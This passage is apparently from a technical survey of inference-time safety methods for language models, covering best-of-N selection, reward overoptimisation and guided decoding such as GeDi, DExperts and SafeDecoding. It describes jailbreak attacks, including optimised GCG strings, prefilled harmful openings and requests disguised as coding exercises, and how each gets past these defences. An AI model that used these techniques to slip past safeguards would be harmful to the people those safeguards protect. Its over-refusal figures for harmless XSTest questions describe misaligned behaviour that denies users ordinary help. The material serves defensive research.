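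The method can make any accepted answer at most 1 + R/β times as likely as a random choice would, where R is the range of scores after the cut-off. In the simulation, R was 4 and β was 1, so the limit was 5 times. A random choice was harmful 2.5% of the time, so the weighted choice could be harmful at most 12.5% of the time, even with unlimited draws. The measured share was much lower, between 1.5% and 2.4%. With β at 0.02, the harmful share reached 15% at 8,192 draws.

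In the language model experiment, the weighted choice kept the harmful share closer to the 9.1% of a random choice than best-of-N did. This made the results safer when Beaver ranked the answers, but less safe when Skywork did. With Skywork at N = 256, 8.7% of the answers from the weighted choice were harmful, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe answers, so picking the top one removed many of the detector's mistakes, and the weighted choice lost part of that benefit. The weighted choice is therefore best used to limit the harm from a bad reward model, though it gives up some safety if the reward model is good.

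### Is best-of-N a good method on average?

Theorists disagree about how good best-of-N can be even when N is well chosen. Huang and colleagues judge a method by the average true quality of its answers and compare it with an ideal model that writes high-quality answers more often. They show that best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most about

C/N + √N·ε,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base model's answers (not the share of false acceptances, as above), and C measures how rarely the base model writes answers like those of the ideal model. The term C/N shrinks as N grows because good candidates become more likely to turn up. The term √N·ε grows because of overoptimisation. With C = 2 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is about 0.20 for N = 10, 0.03 for N = 100 and 0.10 for N = 10,000.

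Even with the best N, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. For an error of 0.001, that is a tenfold difference, ignoring constant factors. Huang and colleagues trace the problem to N controlling both how widely the program searches and how heavily it relies on the reward model. Their own method uses β to control that reliance, so more candidates can't push the result below a guaranteed level.

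Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict by measuring the win rate instead, which is the probability that the released answer is better than a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. (Block is an author of both papers.) They argue that this fits reward models better, because people supply comparisons rather than numerical grades. Doubling all the scores changes the average squared error but not which answer wins. They correspondingly measure the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong answer from a pair of ordinary ones.

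By this standard, best-of-N with the right N is as good as any method that only samples and scores answers, apart from a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block add that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the more complicated alternative, either giving better answers or needing fewer samples. But their bounds are too loose to use for choosing N. If the reward model gets 5% of pairs wrong, the bound on the lost win rate exceeds 100% at N = 7, even ignoring the constants.

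The two verdicts are compatible. Both papers find that best-of-N gets worse when N is too large, but their measures treat rare, serious mistakes differently. When best-of-N looks bad on average quality, it is because the reward model badly misjudges a few unusual answers. Sriraman and Block point out that such answers hardly affect the win rate. If a medical chatbot gives 999 excellent answers and recommends one fatal dose, its win rate drops by only a tenth of a percentage point, the same as if that one answer had been clumsy. Average quality can reflect the difference only if the scale gives enough weight to severe harm. Neither measure counts harmful answers separately, so the defence of best-of-N as a way to improve quality does not show that it is safe.

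Sriraman and Block also propose a simple variant that suits safety better, in which the program draws N answers and picks one at random from the top N/M. However large N becomes, no answer is more than about M times as likely as under the base model. Applied to the accepted toasts in the earlier example, with N = 256 and M = 16, this variant would release a demeaning toast 8.5% of the time, compared with 72% for best-of-256. Apparent quality would fall only slightly. By the reward model's scores, the answer would beat a random one about 97% of the time instead of 99.6%.

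### Combining reward and harm in one score

Constrained best-of-N gives no extra credit to the safer answers among those that pass the detector. An alternative is to rank answers by r − λc, where r is the reward, c is a harm score from a separate cost model, and λ is the amount of reward that one unit of harm cancels out. This λ is unrelated to the one in the weights above. Developers often set it by hand, but *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates it from a limit on the average harm score.

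The method uses 2,000 prompts, with 20 answers to each from the base model, to estimate the average harm score of the answers that the combined score would favour at any given λ. This average can only fall as λ rises, so a binary search finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. The theory assumes a smooth reweighting of the base model's answers, which best-of-N only approximates. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and best-of-20, the measured average still met every achievable limit.

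| Limit on average harm score | λ | Measured average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

Lower scores mean less harm. The last small improvement, from −4.38 to −4.52, required a tenfold increase in λ, and at that setting the reward hardly influences the choice. The program can only select from what the base model writes, so no λ would have brought the average down to −5.

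The limit has no fixed meaning, because a model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a Qwen model because the two models started from different levels. The limit also applies only to the average, so nine answers that score −5 and one that scores 5 would satisfy a limit of −4. A high reward can also outweigh harm. With λ at 0.61, an answer with a harm score 5 points worse than another's is still chosen if its reward is just over 3 points higher.

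Two automatic evaluations gave different results on how much λ matters. When a separate pair of reward and cost models scored the answers, best-of-N without a harm penalty was very harmful, and the calculated λ gave the best balance of any method tested that leaves the weights unchanged. But when GPT-4o-mini graded the same answers, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues prefer the first evaluation because GPT-4o-mini's grades for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated, at 0.73, which suggests that it was mostly grading overall quality. That is plausible, but the reward and cost models that scored the answers come from the same project as the data used to train the models that selected them, so the two pairs of models may share some mistakes.

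Such mistakes matter because the combined score multiplies any error in c by λ. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that cost models trained on comparisons are especially error-prone. When two harmless answers are compared, training still pushes up the harm score of the slightly less safe one. The paper also reports that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words, scoring "No—social engineering is dangerous and unethical; do not attempt it" as unsafe. It rated 94 of 1,000 answers safe, whereas a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels rated 786 safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those.

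A system could first discard the answers that the detector rejects and then rank the rest by r − λc. This should reduce amplification if the cost model gives a high cost to some of the harmful answers that the detector missed, but it will help very little if the two models make the same mistakes.

### Choosing N

The best N depends on the reward model, the base model and the prompt, and it can't be found from the reward scores because they keep rising as N grows. Schweisthal and colleagues instead estimate it from past records that contain one answer per prompt and its actual outcome, such as whether the answer was correct. For each prompt, they sample extra answers from the base model to see how highly the logged answer ranks by reward, and therefore how likely best-of-N would be to release it. A second model predicts the outcomes of the extra answers, and they use the logged outcomes to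 correct its errors. The same extra answers can be used for every value of N.

The paper then offers two rules for choosing N, the number of answers sampled. The simpler rule picks the N with the highest estimated quality. The more cautious rule calculates a lower confidence bound on each N's improvement over a single answer, then picks the N with the highest bound, or stays at N = 1 if no bound is above zero. The bounds hold for all the candidate values at once, which guards against picking an N that looks good only by chance.

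Estimates for a large N are uncertain because few logged answers rank high enough to be informative. With reweighting alone, 1,319 logged answers would be about as informative about best-of-256 as 10 answers produced by best-of-256 itself. The second model's predictions improve the estimates only to the extent that they are accurate.

The cautious rule protects average quality, so it would protect safety only if the logs recorded harm as an outcome. Measuring rare harm also takes a lot of data. If 0.5% of released answers are harmful, estimating that rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 5,000 labelled answers, even if those answers come from the system being tested.

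A more direct method, which Wachi and colleagues used in their experiment, is to generate a large set of answers to each test prompt, label them all, and simulate every smaller N from the same set. They needed about 183,000 labels for 714 prompts, so they had to use an automatic classifier. Such a test shows whether a particular reward model makes the output more or less harmful over the range of N tested. Skywork's favourable result at N = 256 may not hold at N = 10,000, so anyone who raises N beyond the tested range or replaces the reward model would have to run the test again.

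## How can a detector change which word comes next?

Guided decoding changes the probabilities of possible next tokens as the model writes, whereas resampling and best-of-N can only choose among answers that the base model writes unaided. Guided decoding methods differ mainly in how they rate the candidates for the next token. The earliest methods ignored the context, while later ones used ratings from language models that had processed all of the text so far.

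### Word lists and fixed penalties

The crudest detector is a list of banned words. Whenever a listed word could come next, the program sets that word's probability to zero and scales up the probabilities of the other words. Gehman and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with a public list of profanity and slurs. On the toxic prompts in their RealToxicityPrompts dataset, the probability that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic fell only from 0.88 to 0.81.

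A list of banned words misses some harmful text because ordinary words can be harmful in combination. Take the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". If the next word is "her", the sentence is probably about to describe an assault. If it is "his", he may be picking up his coat. A list could not reasonably ban either word. Lists also block harmless text. For example, a ban on "senile" would interfere with an answer about senile dementia.

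Gehman and colleagues also tested a softer version, called vocabulary shifting. They used labelled text to learn how strongly each token is associated with toxic and with non-toxic writing. The program then adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's score before the softmax. Since the softmax takes exponentials, a penalty of 2 cuts a token's odds against an unpenalised token to about 14% of what they were. Vocabulary shifting brought the figure for toxic prompts to 0.80, hardly better than the word list. A token's adjustment is the same in every sentence, so "her" gets the same bonus or penalty after "he grabbed" as after "he thanked".

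### PPLM: changing the model's internal state

PPLM, short for "plug and play language model", does take the context into account. Dathathri and colleagues published it in 2020. Its detector is a small classifier that works on the base model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes on the way to its next-token scores. For every new token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the base model on the text so far, and the classifier estimates toxicity from the hidden states.
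2. It computes the gradient, which shows how the estimate would change if each of those numbers rose slightly.
3. It moves the numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the estimate.
4. It runs the model again with the changed numbers and repeats the process, typically up to 10 times.
5. It picks the next token from the resulting probabilities.

PPLM needs full access to the model's internals, and it is slow. Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds for each continuation of up to 20 tokens, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Generating 25 continuations for each of their 100,000 prompts, one at a time, would have taken over a year, so they ran PPLM on only 10,000 prompts, with 10 continuations each. The table also includes a version of GPT-2 that they trained further on non-toxic documents.

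| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Continuations per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 25 |
| Word list | 0.81 | 0.43 | 25 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.80 | 0.39 | 25 |
| Further training | 0.59 | 0.23 | 25 |
| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 | 10 |

The comparison favours PPLM, the apparent winner, because it had 10 chances to fail on each prompt and the others had 25. Plain GPT-2 would also have done better with 10. Its figures would have been 0.57 on toxic prompts and 0.23 on non-toxic ones if all prompts of one type carried the same risk. The risk is uneven, so the true figures would be somewhat higher. Having fewer chances to fail could therefore explain up to 0.31 of PPLM's 0.39 improvement on toxic prompts, and up to 0.25 of its 0.31 improvement on non-toxic ones.

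### GeDi: rating every token at once

A more direct approach would be to attach each candidate token to the text and have a classifier score the result. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so writing a single token would take about 50,000 runs of the classifier. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) gets the same kind of rating with much less computation.

They replaced the classifier with a small language model, trained on texts that each began with a label such as "toxic" or "non-toxic". Given a label, this model predicts how a text of that kind would continue. Two runs, one with each label, give probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Bayes' rule then turns these into the probability that the text is non-toxic. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, it is

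P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / [P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)].

Suppose the retirement toast has reached the word "too", and the text so far is equally likely under both labels. The small model gives "senile" a probability of 0.02 under the non-toxic label and 0.18 under the toxic one. If the toast continued with "senile", its chance of being non-toxic would be 0.02/(0.02 + 0.18) = 10%. For "busy", with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.08, the chance is 60%. The program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by this chance, raised to a power ω that sets the strength of the effect, and rescales the results so they add up to one. If the base model gave the two words equal probability and ω is 1, "busy" becomes six times as likely as "senile".

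The recommended settings are much more aggressive, with ω at 30, although a correction for text length makes the ratings milder. The program also deletes the worst-rated tokens, which can together hold up to 80% of the probability, but it keeps any token rated above 80%.

Comparing two labels also keeps the small model's writing habits from affecting the base model. A small model trained on film reviews tends to give words like "cinematic" a high probability under both a "positive" and a "negative" label. The two cancel out in the formula, so only the difference in tone affects the base model. Krause and colleagues guided a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with a model less than a quarter of its size, which raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token.

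### DExperts: adding the difference between two models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the step of calculating a probability of toxicity. They trained two copies of GPT-2 on online comments that people had rated. One copy, the expert, learned from 1.4 million comments that no rater had called toxic. The other, the anti-expert, learned from 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic. At each step, all three models process the same text, and the program combines their logits, which are the raw scores before the softmax:

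new probabilities = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)).

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each token by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities for that token, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If both small models give a token the same probability, this factor is 1 and only the rescaling changes the token's probability, even if the token is rude in other contexts.

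Here is one step for the toast, with a three-word vocabulary and α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used.

| Next word | Base logit | Expert logit | Anti-expert logit | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| senile | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 + 2(0.5 − 1.5) = 0 | 58% | 9% |
| busy | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 + 2(1.5 − 1) = 2 | 21% | 67% |
| tired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2(1 − 1) = 1 | 21% | 24% |

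"Tired" gains a little although its logit hasn't changed, because the probabilities have to add up to one. "Senile" still comes up 9% of the time, so the method makes a bad word rarer without ruling it out. To keep the text fluent, the program first applies top-p sampling to the base model's probabilities, then reweights only the tokens that remain. The two small models therefore can't introduce a word that the base model gives a very low probability.

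Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the same dataset, generating 25 continuations per prompt with each method. PPLM was again too slow for the full set, so they tested it on 1,000 prompts. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a larger language model can predict the text more accurately.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
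|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 25 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 33 | 25.39 |
| Further training | 0.360 | 31 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small | 0.118 | 38 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large | 0.128 | 32 | 0.33 |

DExperts had the lowest toxicity, with a modest loss of fluency. GeDi had a perplexity of 60, although Krause and colleagues claimed that it made GPT-2 less toxic without hurting the quality of the writing. The deletion step may explain this, since it can force the model to use words it would rarely produce otherwise.

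The two studies' results for PPLM are hard to reconcile. It looked strong in the first, scoring 0.17 on non-toxic prompts, and nearly useless in the second. The number of draws explains part of the difference, but with 25 continuations the first study's PPLM would still have scored at most about 0.37. Liu and colleagues also used a larger version of GPT-2, retrained the classifier to fit it, and chose PPLM's settings on only 20 prompts because the method was slow. Any of these changes could have weakened it. Whatever the cause, PPLM is too slow to be practical, since it took 270 times as long as plain GPT-2.

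The scores for DExperts may be slightly too favorable. Jigsaw published the comments that trained the two small models and also runs Perspective API, which scored the results, so the models and the API may share some mistakes. Human raters who compared single continuations called DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent. This advantage is smaller than the table suggests, but most single continuations of a non-toxic prompt are harmless anyway.

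Two further experiments show why DExperts appealed to people who couldn't retrain a large model. An expert and anti-expert trained on far less data, including only about 650 toxic comments, reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did, and training on that amount took about three minutes. DExperts also reduced toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111 on a small version of GPT-3, using OpenAI's interface, which gave the probabilities of only the 100 most likely tokens.

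### A later test reverses the order

In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) reran the older methods on 1,199 prompts that the dataset marks as challenging, and rescored everything because Perspective changes over time. At a temperature of 0.1 and with three continuations per prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 64% of prompts. DExperts reduced this to 56% and GeDi to 25%.

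The low temperature is the most likely reason for the reversal. It concentrates almost all the probability on one token, so top-p sampling may leave DExperts only one token to choose from. Perplexity rose only from 4.13 to 4.18, which fits this explanation because it suggests the text barely changed. Many chatbots run at low temperatures, so this weakness matters more than the 2021 results suggest.

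Newer base models may also be harder to steer. Saglam and Kalogerias tested RAD and SASA, two later methods that adjust token probabilities with a learned toxicity score, sampling 25 continuations per prompt at a temperature of 1. At the strongest setting, RAD cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 99% to 23% for GPT-2, but only from 64% to 49% for Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025. SASA cut it from 99% to 44% for GPT-2 and from 64% to 60% for Qwen3-4B.

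Saglam and Kalogerias's own competing method follows a gradient, as PPLM does, but it adjusts the numerical form of the prompt instead of the hidden states, and it estimates the gradient by trying small random changes. With GPT-2 at low temperature, only 0.3% of prompts led to a toxic continuation. A low figure was almost guaranteed, however, because the program keeps adjusting until Perspective scores the output below 0.5, and Perspective also did the grading. When a different detector graded the continuations, the average maximum toxicity for GPT-2 was 0.114, barely better than the 0.121 for RAD at similar fluency. The advantage was clearer on Qwen3-4B, at 0.091 against 0.237.

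### From toxic sentences to refusals

Chat models rarely insult people without being asked, so research on guided decoding has shifted to jailbreaks. The aim is usually to make the model refuse, and the first few words of its answer largely determine whether it does. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed that when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely opening, words like "Sorry" are still among the top candidates. Their method tries to make those words the most likely instead.

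They first made an expert by training a copy of the chat model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. At each guided step, the program draws up a shortlist of at least five tokens that rank high in both models. It then scores each one as

p + α(p′ − p),

where p is the base model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α is 3. Suppose a jailbreak gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.30 and 0.60. The new scores are 0.90 + 3(0.30 − 0.90) = −0.90 for "Sure" and 0.05 + 3(0.60 − 0.05) = 1.70 for "Sorry", so the answer opens with "Sorry". The program does this for the first two tokens only and then lets the base model continue alone. As a result, the time per token rose by just 3% for Llama 2 and 7% for Vicuna, an early chat model with weak safety training.

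On Vicuna, SafeDecoding cut the success rate of the GCG attack, which adds an optimised string of odd-looking text to the request, from 100% to 4%. It cut the success rate of another attack, DeepInception, from 100% to zero. These rates come from searching the answers for stock refusal phrases, which favours a method designed to put such phrases at the start. However, GPT-4 also graded the answers, and its average harm rating for GCG fell from 4.7 to 1.12 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most of the improvement was real. SafeDecoding's weakness is that some answers begin with a refusal but comply after the second token. Xu and colleagues call such cases rare, but they report 31 in 250 answers, or 12%.

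### Where two tokens are not enough

SafeDecoding protects the start of an answer, so an attacker can bypass that protection by supplying the opening words. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) gave models the first 10 tokens of harmful answers. Vicuna continued with harmful text 68% of the time without a defence and 65% with SafeDecoding. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 33% and 34%.

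Their own method keeps the guidance on for longer and makes it faster. A small model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained to break off even after a harmful opening, drafts several tokens at a time, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. This is speculative sampling, a common way to speed up text generation. Here it also serves as a detector, because the two models' predictions usually match on a harmless request but differ when the small model would refuse and the large one would comply. While agreement is high, the program mostly follows the large model's predictions. When agreement drops, the program also allows the tokens that the small model rates most likely, including refusals that the large model ranks too low to consider.

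With 10 harmful tokens supplied, the attack success rate was 11% for Vicuna and 4% for Llama 2 7B. Generation took between 71% and 92% of the normal time per token. The small model made the large one perform worse in some cases, and Llama 2 13B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 32.3% to 26.5%.

SafeDecoding also makes models refuse more harmless requests, but estimates of the increase vary widely. The usual test is XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues found that false refusals by Llama 2 7B rose from 20.0% to 28.4% when a language model judged the answers, and from 26.8% to 65.6% when a program searched for refusal phrases. With their own method, the rates rose only to 20.8% and 30.4%. The SafeInfer study, described below, reports a rise from 17.8% to 80.3% with SafeDecoding, but its description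 of the measure is muddled because it says that the refusal rate counts answers that fully comply. The language model's 28.4% is probably the best of the three estimates, because a phrase search can count a helpful answer as a refusal if it contains an apology.

### Subtracting a harmful model

*SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) uses an anti-expert, a copy of the chat model trained on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, and reduces the probability of the tokens this copy favours. It also edits activations based on examples of safe answers. On direct harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, the attack success rate for Llama 2 fell from 20.0% to 2.7%, compared with 4.9% for SafeDecoding. False refusals rose only from 17.8% to 20.1%.

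Nearly all of this came from the subtraction, which by itself brought the AdvBench figure down to 1.9%, while activation editing alone left it at 14.6%. The results were much weaker on Mistral 7B, where 21.5% of the AdvBench requests still succeeded, down from 65.0%. SafeInfer did best on HarmEval, a new set of questions that Banerjee and colleagues wrote. They also took the training examples for the harmful copy from HarmEval, so that result is weak evidence of how well the method works on unfamiliar requests.

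Contrastive decoding methods use the difference between two sets of predictions, and they don't always need a second model. Self-CD compares the same chat model's predictions with and without a safety instruction. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) instead uses an adaptive form of contrastive decoding to reduce needless refusals. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) extends contrastive decoding to models that process images. Its method, SafeCoDe, had lower attack success rates than the other defences tested on three benchmarks, including with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

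### SafeDecoding against newer attacks

The early results for SafeDecoding did not hold up well. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it against seven kinds of jailbreak, several of them newer than the method. The average attack success rate fell from 69.0% to 67.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 87.7% to 80.7% for Mistral 7B. With SafeDecoding on, one attack's success rate against Qwen rose from 6% to 33%.

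The expert's training may explain this. It was trained to refuse 36 plainly harmful requests, while many newer jailbreaks disguise the request, for instance as a coding exercise. If the expert doesn't recognise a request as harmful, its probabilities look much like the base model's, so the formula has little difference to amplify. Direct requests are easier to recognise, and SafeDecoding did help Mistral with those, cutting the success rate on AdvBench from 56% to 37%.

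A much simpler defence did far better in the same experiment. When each model judged its own answer for harm and the system blocked the ones it flagged, the average attack success rate was 19.9% for Qwen and 6.4% for Mistral. Zhao and colleagues point out that blocking tends to turn away more harmless requests. But unlike SafeDecoding, it checks what the model wrote after the first two tokens.

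## Can the risk of an unfinished answer be predicted well enough to steer by?

Judging whole answers catches harm that begins after SafeDecoding has stopped, but only after the model has written it. Some other guided decoding methods try to predict the outcome while the answer is unfinished. At each step, they estimate how likely the finished answer is to be safe if a particular token comes next, and they favour the tokens with the highest estimates.

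### Why fragments need a forecast

A detector trained on whole answers can misjudge a fragment that is harmless so far but about to turn harmful. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, give the example of a user who asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. Mistral 7B opened with a disclaimer about illegal activities and then wrote "I can certainly provide some". One version continued with "advice" and went on to planning a theft and avoiding getting caught, while another continued with "tips" and turned to appraising jewellery.

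A fragment can also seem more harmful than the full answer turns out to be. When a user asked how to make a crack pipe, the same model began as if it were giving instructions but then warned that making one is illegal and dangerous. A detector that stopped it at the opening words would have blocked a harmless answer.

The quantity to predict is a fragment's value, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the base model completes it. One could measure this by having the model complete the fragment thousands of times and counting the safe results. Before the first token, the value is p, the prompt's chance of getting a safe answer. After the last token, it is 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it is harmful. In between, it is the average of the values that each possible next token would lead to, weighted by the base model's probabilities for those tokens.

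Suppose the retirement toast has reached the word "too" and there are three possible next words. "Senile" has a probability of 0.10 and a value of 0.05. "Busy" has a probability of 0.50 and a value of 0.98. "Old" has a probability of 0.40 and a value of 0.60, because the toast could continue with "too old to take orders from anyone" or "too old to remember our names". The value at "too" is therefore 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.735.

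### Training a network to make the forecast

Completing every fragment thousands of times would be far too slow, so researchers train a network to predict the value. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. In the simpler one, the base model writes complete answers, a detector or reward model scores them, and every fragment of an answer gets that answer's final score as its label. These labels are noisy because the same opening can lead to good and bad answers. But a network that minimises the squared error learns the value, which is the average label for each kind of fragment.

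The other way uses the averaging rule. The network's target for a fragment is the average of its own predictions one token later, and the detector scores only finished answers. The network can therefore train on answers that the base model didn't write, but computing the averages still requires the base model's probabilities. Either way, the network learns to predict the detector's verdict, so it reproduces the detector's false acceptances and false rejections and adds errors of its own.

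Einbinder and colleagues used the simpler method. Their network has three layers and takes the base model's hidden states as input, as PPLM's classifier does. They trained it on 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, which Llama 3.1 8B had labelled safe or unsafe. The table shows how often the network gave a random unsafe answer a worse score than a random safe one, and what share of the unsafe answers it classified as unsafe at a threshold of 0.5.

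| Prompts | Correct ranking, first quarter of answer | Correct ranking, last quarter | Unsafe answers recognised, first quarter | Unsafe answers recognised, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 95% | 96% | 70% | 69% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 95% | 96% | 78% | 76% |
| BeaverTails | 96% | 94% | 53% | 59% |

The forecasts were about as good in the first quarter of an answer as in the last. This is encouraging, but it also suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the prompt. A request for insults is riskier than a request for a recipe, however the answer begins. Steering requires distinguishing the risks of different continuations of the same answer, which these figures don't measure separately.

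The network was also better at ranking answers than at giving accurate probabilities. On average, its predictions differed from the actual frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points.

### Controlled decoding, ARGS and CARDS

Once the program has a value for each candidate token, it needs a rule for using it. Mudgal and colleagues look for new token probabilities Q that raise the expected value without moving far from the base model's probabilities P. They choose Q to maximise

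λ Σ Q(z)V(z) − Σ Q(z) log(Q(z)/P(z)),

where V(z) is the value after adding token z. The second sum is the KL divergence from the base model, and λ sets how much a gain in value counts against it. At the best Q, moving a little probability from one token to another can't improve the total. This means that λV(z) − log(Q(z)/P(z)) must be the same for every token, which gives

Q(z) = P(z)·e^(λV(z))/Z,

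where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This rule is called controlled decoding. If λ is 2, a token with a value of 1 gains a factor of e², or 7.4, over a token with a value of 0.

ARGS, short for "alignment as reward-guided search", adds the score to the token's probability instead. As Einbinder and colleagues describe it, the program takes the K most likely tokens, scores each as P(z) + w·V(z), and picks the highest. With addition, a high value can make up for a very low probability. If one token has a probability of 0.30 and a value of 0.60, another has a probability of 0.02 and a value of 0.99, and w is 1, ARGS picks the unlikely token, by 1.01 to 0.90. Controlled decoding with λ at 1 would make the likely token about ten times as probable as the other.

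ARGS can also use an ordinary reward model, which developers train on complete answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, explain that the program attaches an end-of-answer marker to each candidate, so the reward model scores the fragment as if it were finished. This avoids training a value network but brings back the problem of judging unfinished answers. In their version, the program adds the score to the logarithm of each token's probability, which ranks the tokens just as controlled decoding would with the same scores. GenARM, another method they mention, uses a reward model trained to score individual tokens.

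CARDS uses rejection sampling on segments of an answer, so it can replace a bad segment without restarting the whole answer. It always accepts a candidate whose value V is above a threshold τ, and accepts one below it with probability e^((V − τ)/β). The threshold rises as the answer gets longer. Einbinder and colleagues tested the same rule on single tokens. Below the threshold, the rule has the same effect as controlled decoding with λ = 1/β, but it treats all candidates above the threshold alike.

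Here is what each rule would do with the toast. The CARDS column uses τ = 0.8 and β = 0.1.

| Next word | Value | Base model | Controlled decoding, λ = 2 | ARGS, w = 1 | CARDS rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| senile | 0.05 | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0.01% |
| busy | 0.98 | 50% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| old | 0.60 | 40% | 27% | 0% | 10% |

All three rules make "senile" rarer, but they also make "old" rarer, although most toasts that continue with "old" would be fine.

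Mudgal and colleagues also apply the value to blocks of text. The base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, and the program keeps the one with the highest value, repeating until the answer is complete. They report matching the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. Fewer are enough because each block can add as much KL divergence from the base model as a full round of best-of-K. With four candidates for each of four blocks, the limit on the divergence is 2.5, about the same as for best-of-34. Choosing by blocks can therefore also take fewer candidates to select text that the value network mistakenly scores too highly.

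### Filtering out only the risky tokens

Reweighting changes the probabilities at nearly every step, even if the answer would have been safe anyway. That may cost some helpfulness or fluency for no gain in safety. Einbinder and colleagues propose value-filtered decoding, which leaves the base model alone until a token looks too risky. For each token, the program does the following:

1. It draws one candidate from the base model.
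2. The network estimates the value of the text with that candidate attached.
3. If the value is at least c, the program keeps the candidate.
4. If not, the program draws up to 39 more candidates and keeps the first that passes.
5. If none passes, it keeps the one with the highest value.

In the toast example, a threshold of c = 0.2 removes "senile" and leaves "busy" at 56% and "old" at 44%, the same five-to-four ratio as in the base model. Of all the rules that exclude every token with a value below c, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

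If the values were exact, any threshold c above zero would rule out every harmful answer, provided that at least one first token passes. The value of a fragment is the average of the values one token later, so a fragment with a value of at least c always has at least one next token that passes. A finished answer has a value of either 0 or 1, so only a safe one can pass. The threshold would only determine how early the program stepped in. Einbinder and colleagues state only that the probability of a safe answer never drops below c, but the stronger result follows from their definitions. In practice, harmful answers get through because of the fallback in step 5 and errors in the estimated values.

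### A limit on needless interventions

An intervention is needless if the filter blocks a token in an answer that the base model would have finished safely. With exact values, Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe answers affected is at most

c/(1 − c) × the mean of (1 − p)/p over safe generations.

For c = 0.2 and a prompt with p = 0.9, this gives 0.25 × 0.111, or about 2.8%.

The proof follows the odds that the answer will be harmful, (1 − V)/V, where V is the value of the current fragment. With p = 0.9, the odds start at 1 to 9. The value can fall below 0.2 only if the odds rise above 4 to 1, which is a 36-fold increase. By Bayes' rule, among answers that end up safe, the next token is z with probability P(z)V(z)/V. The average odds after that token are therefore

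Σ [P(z)V(z)/V] × [(1 − V(z))/V(z)] = Σ P(z)(1 − V(z))/V = (1 − V)/V,

the same as before it. In safe answers, the odds behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but doesn't grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a gambler ever multiplies the starting money by 36 to one in 36, or 2.8%.

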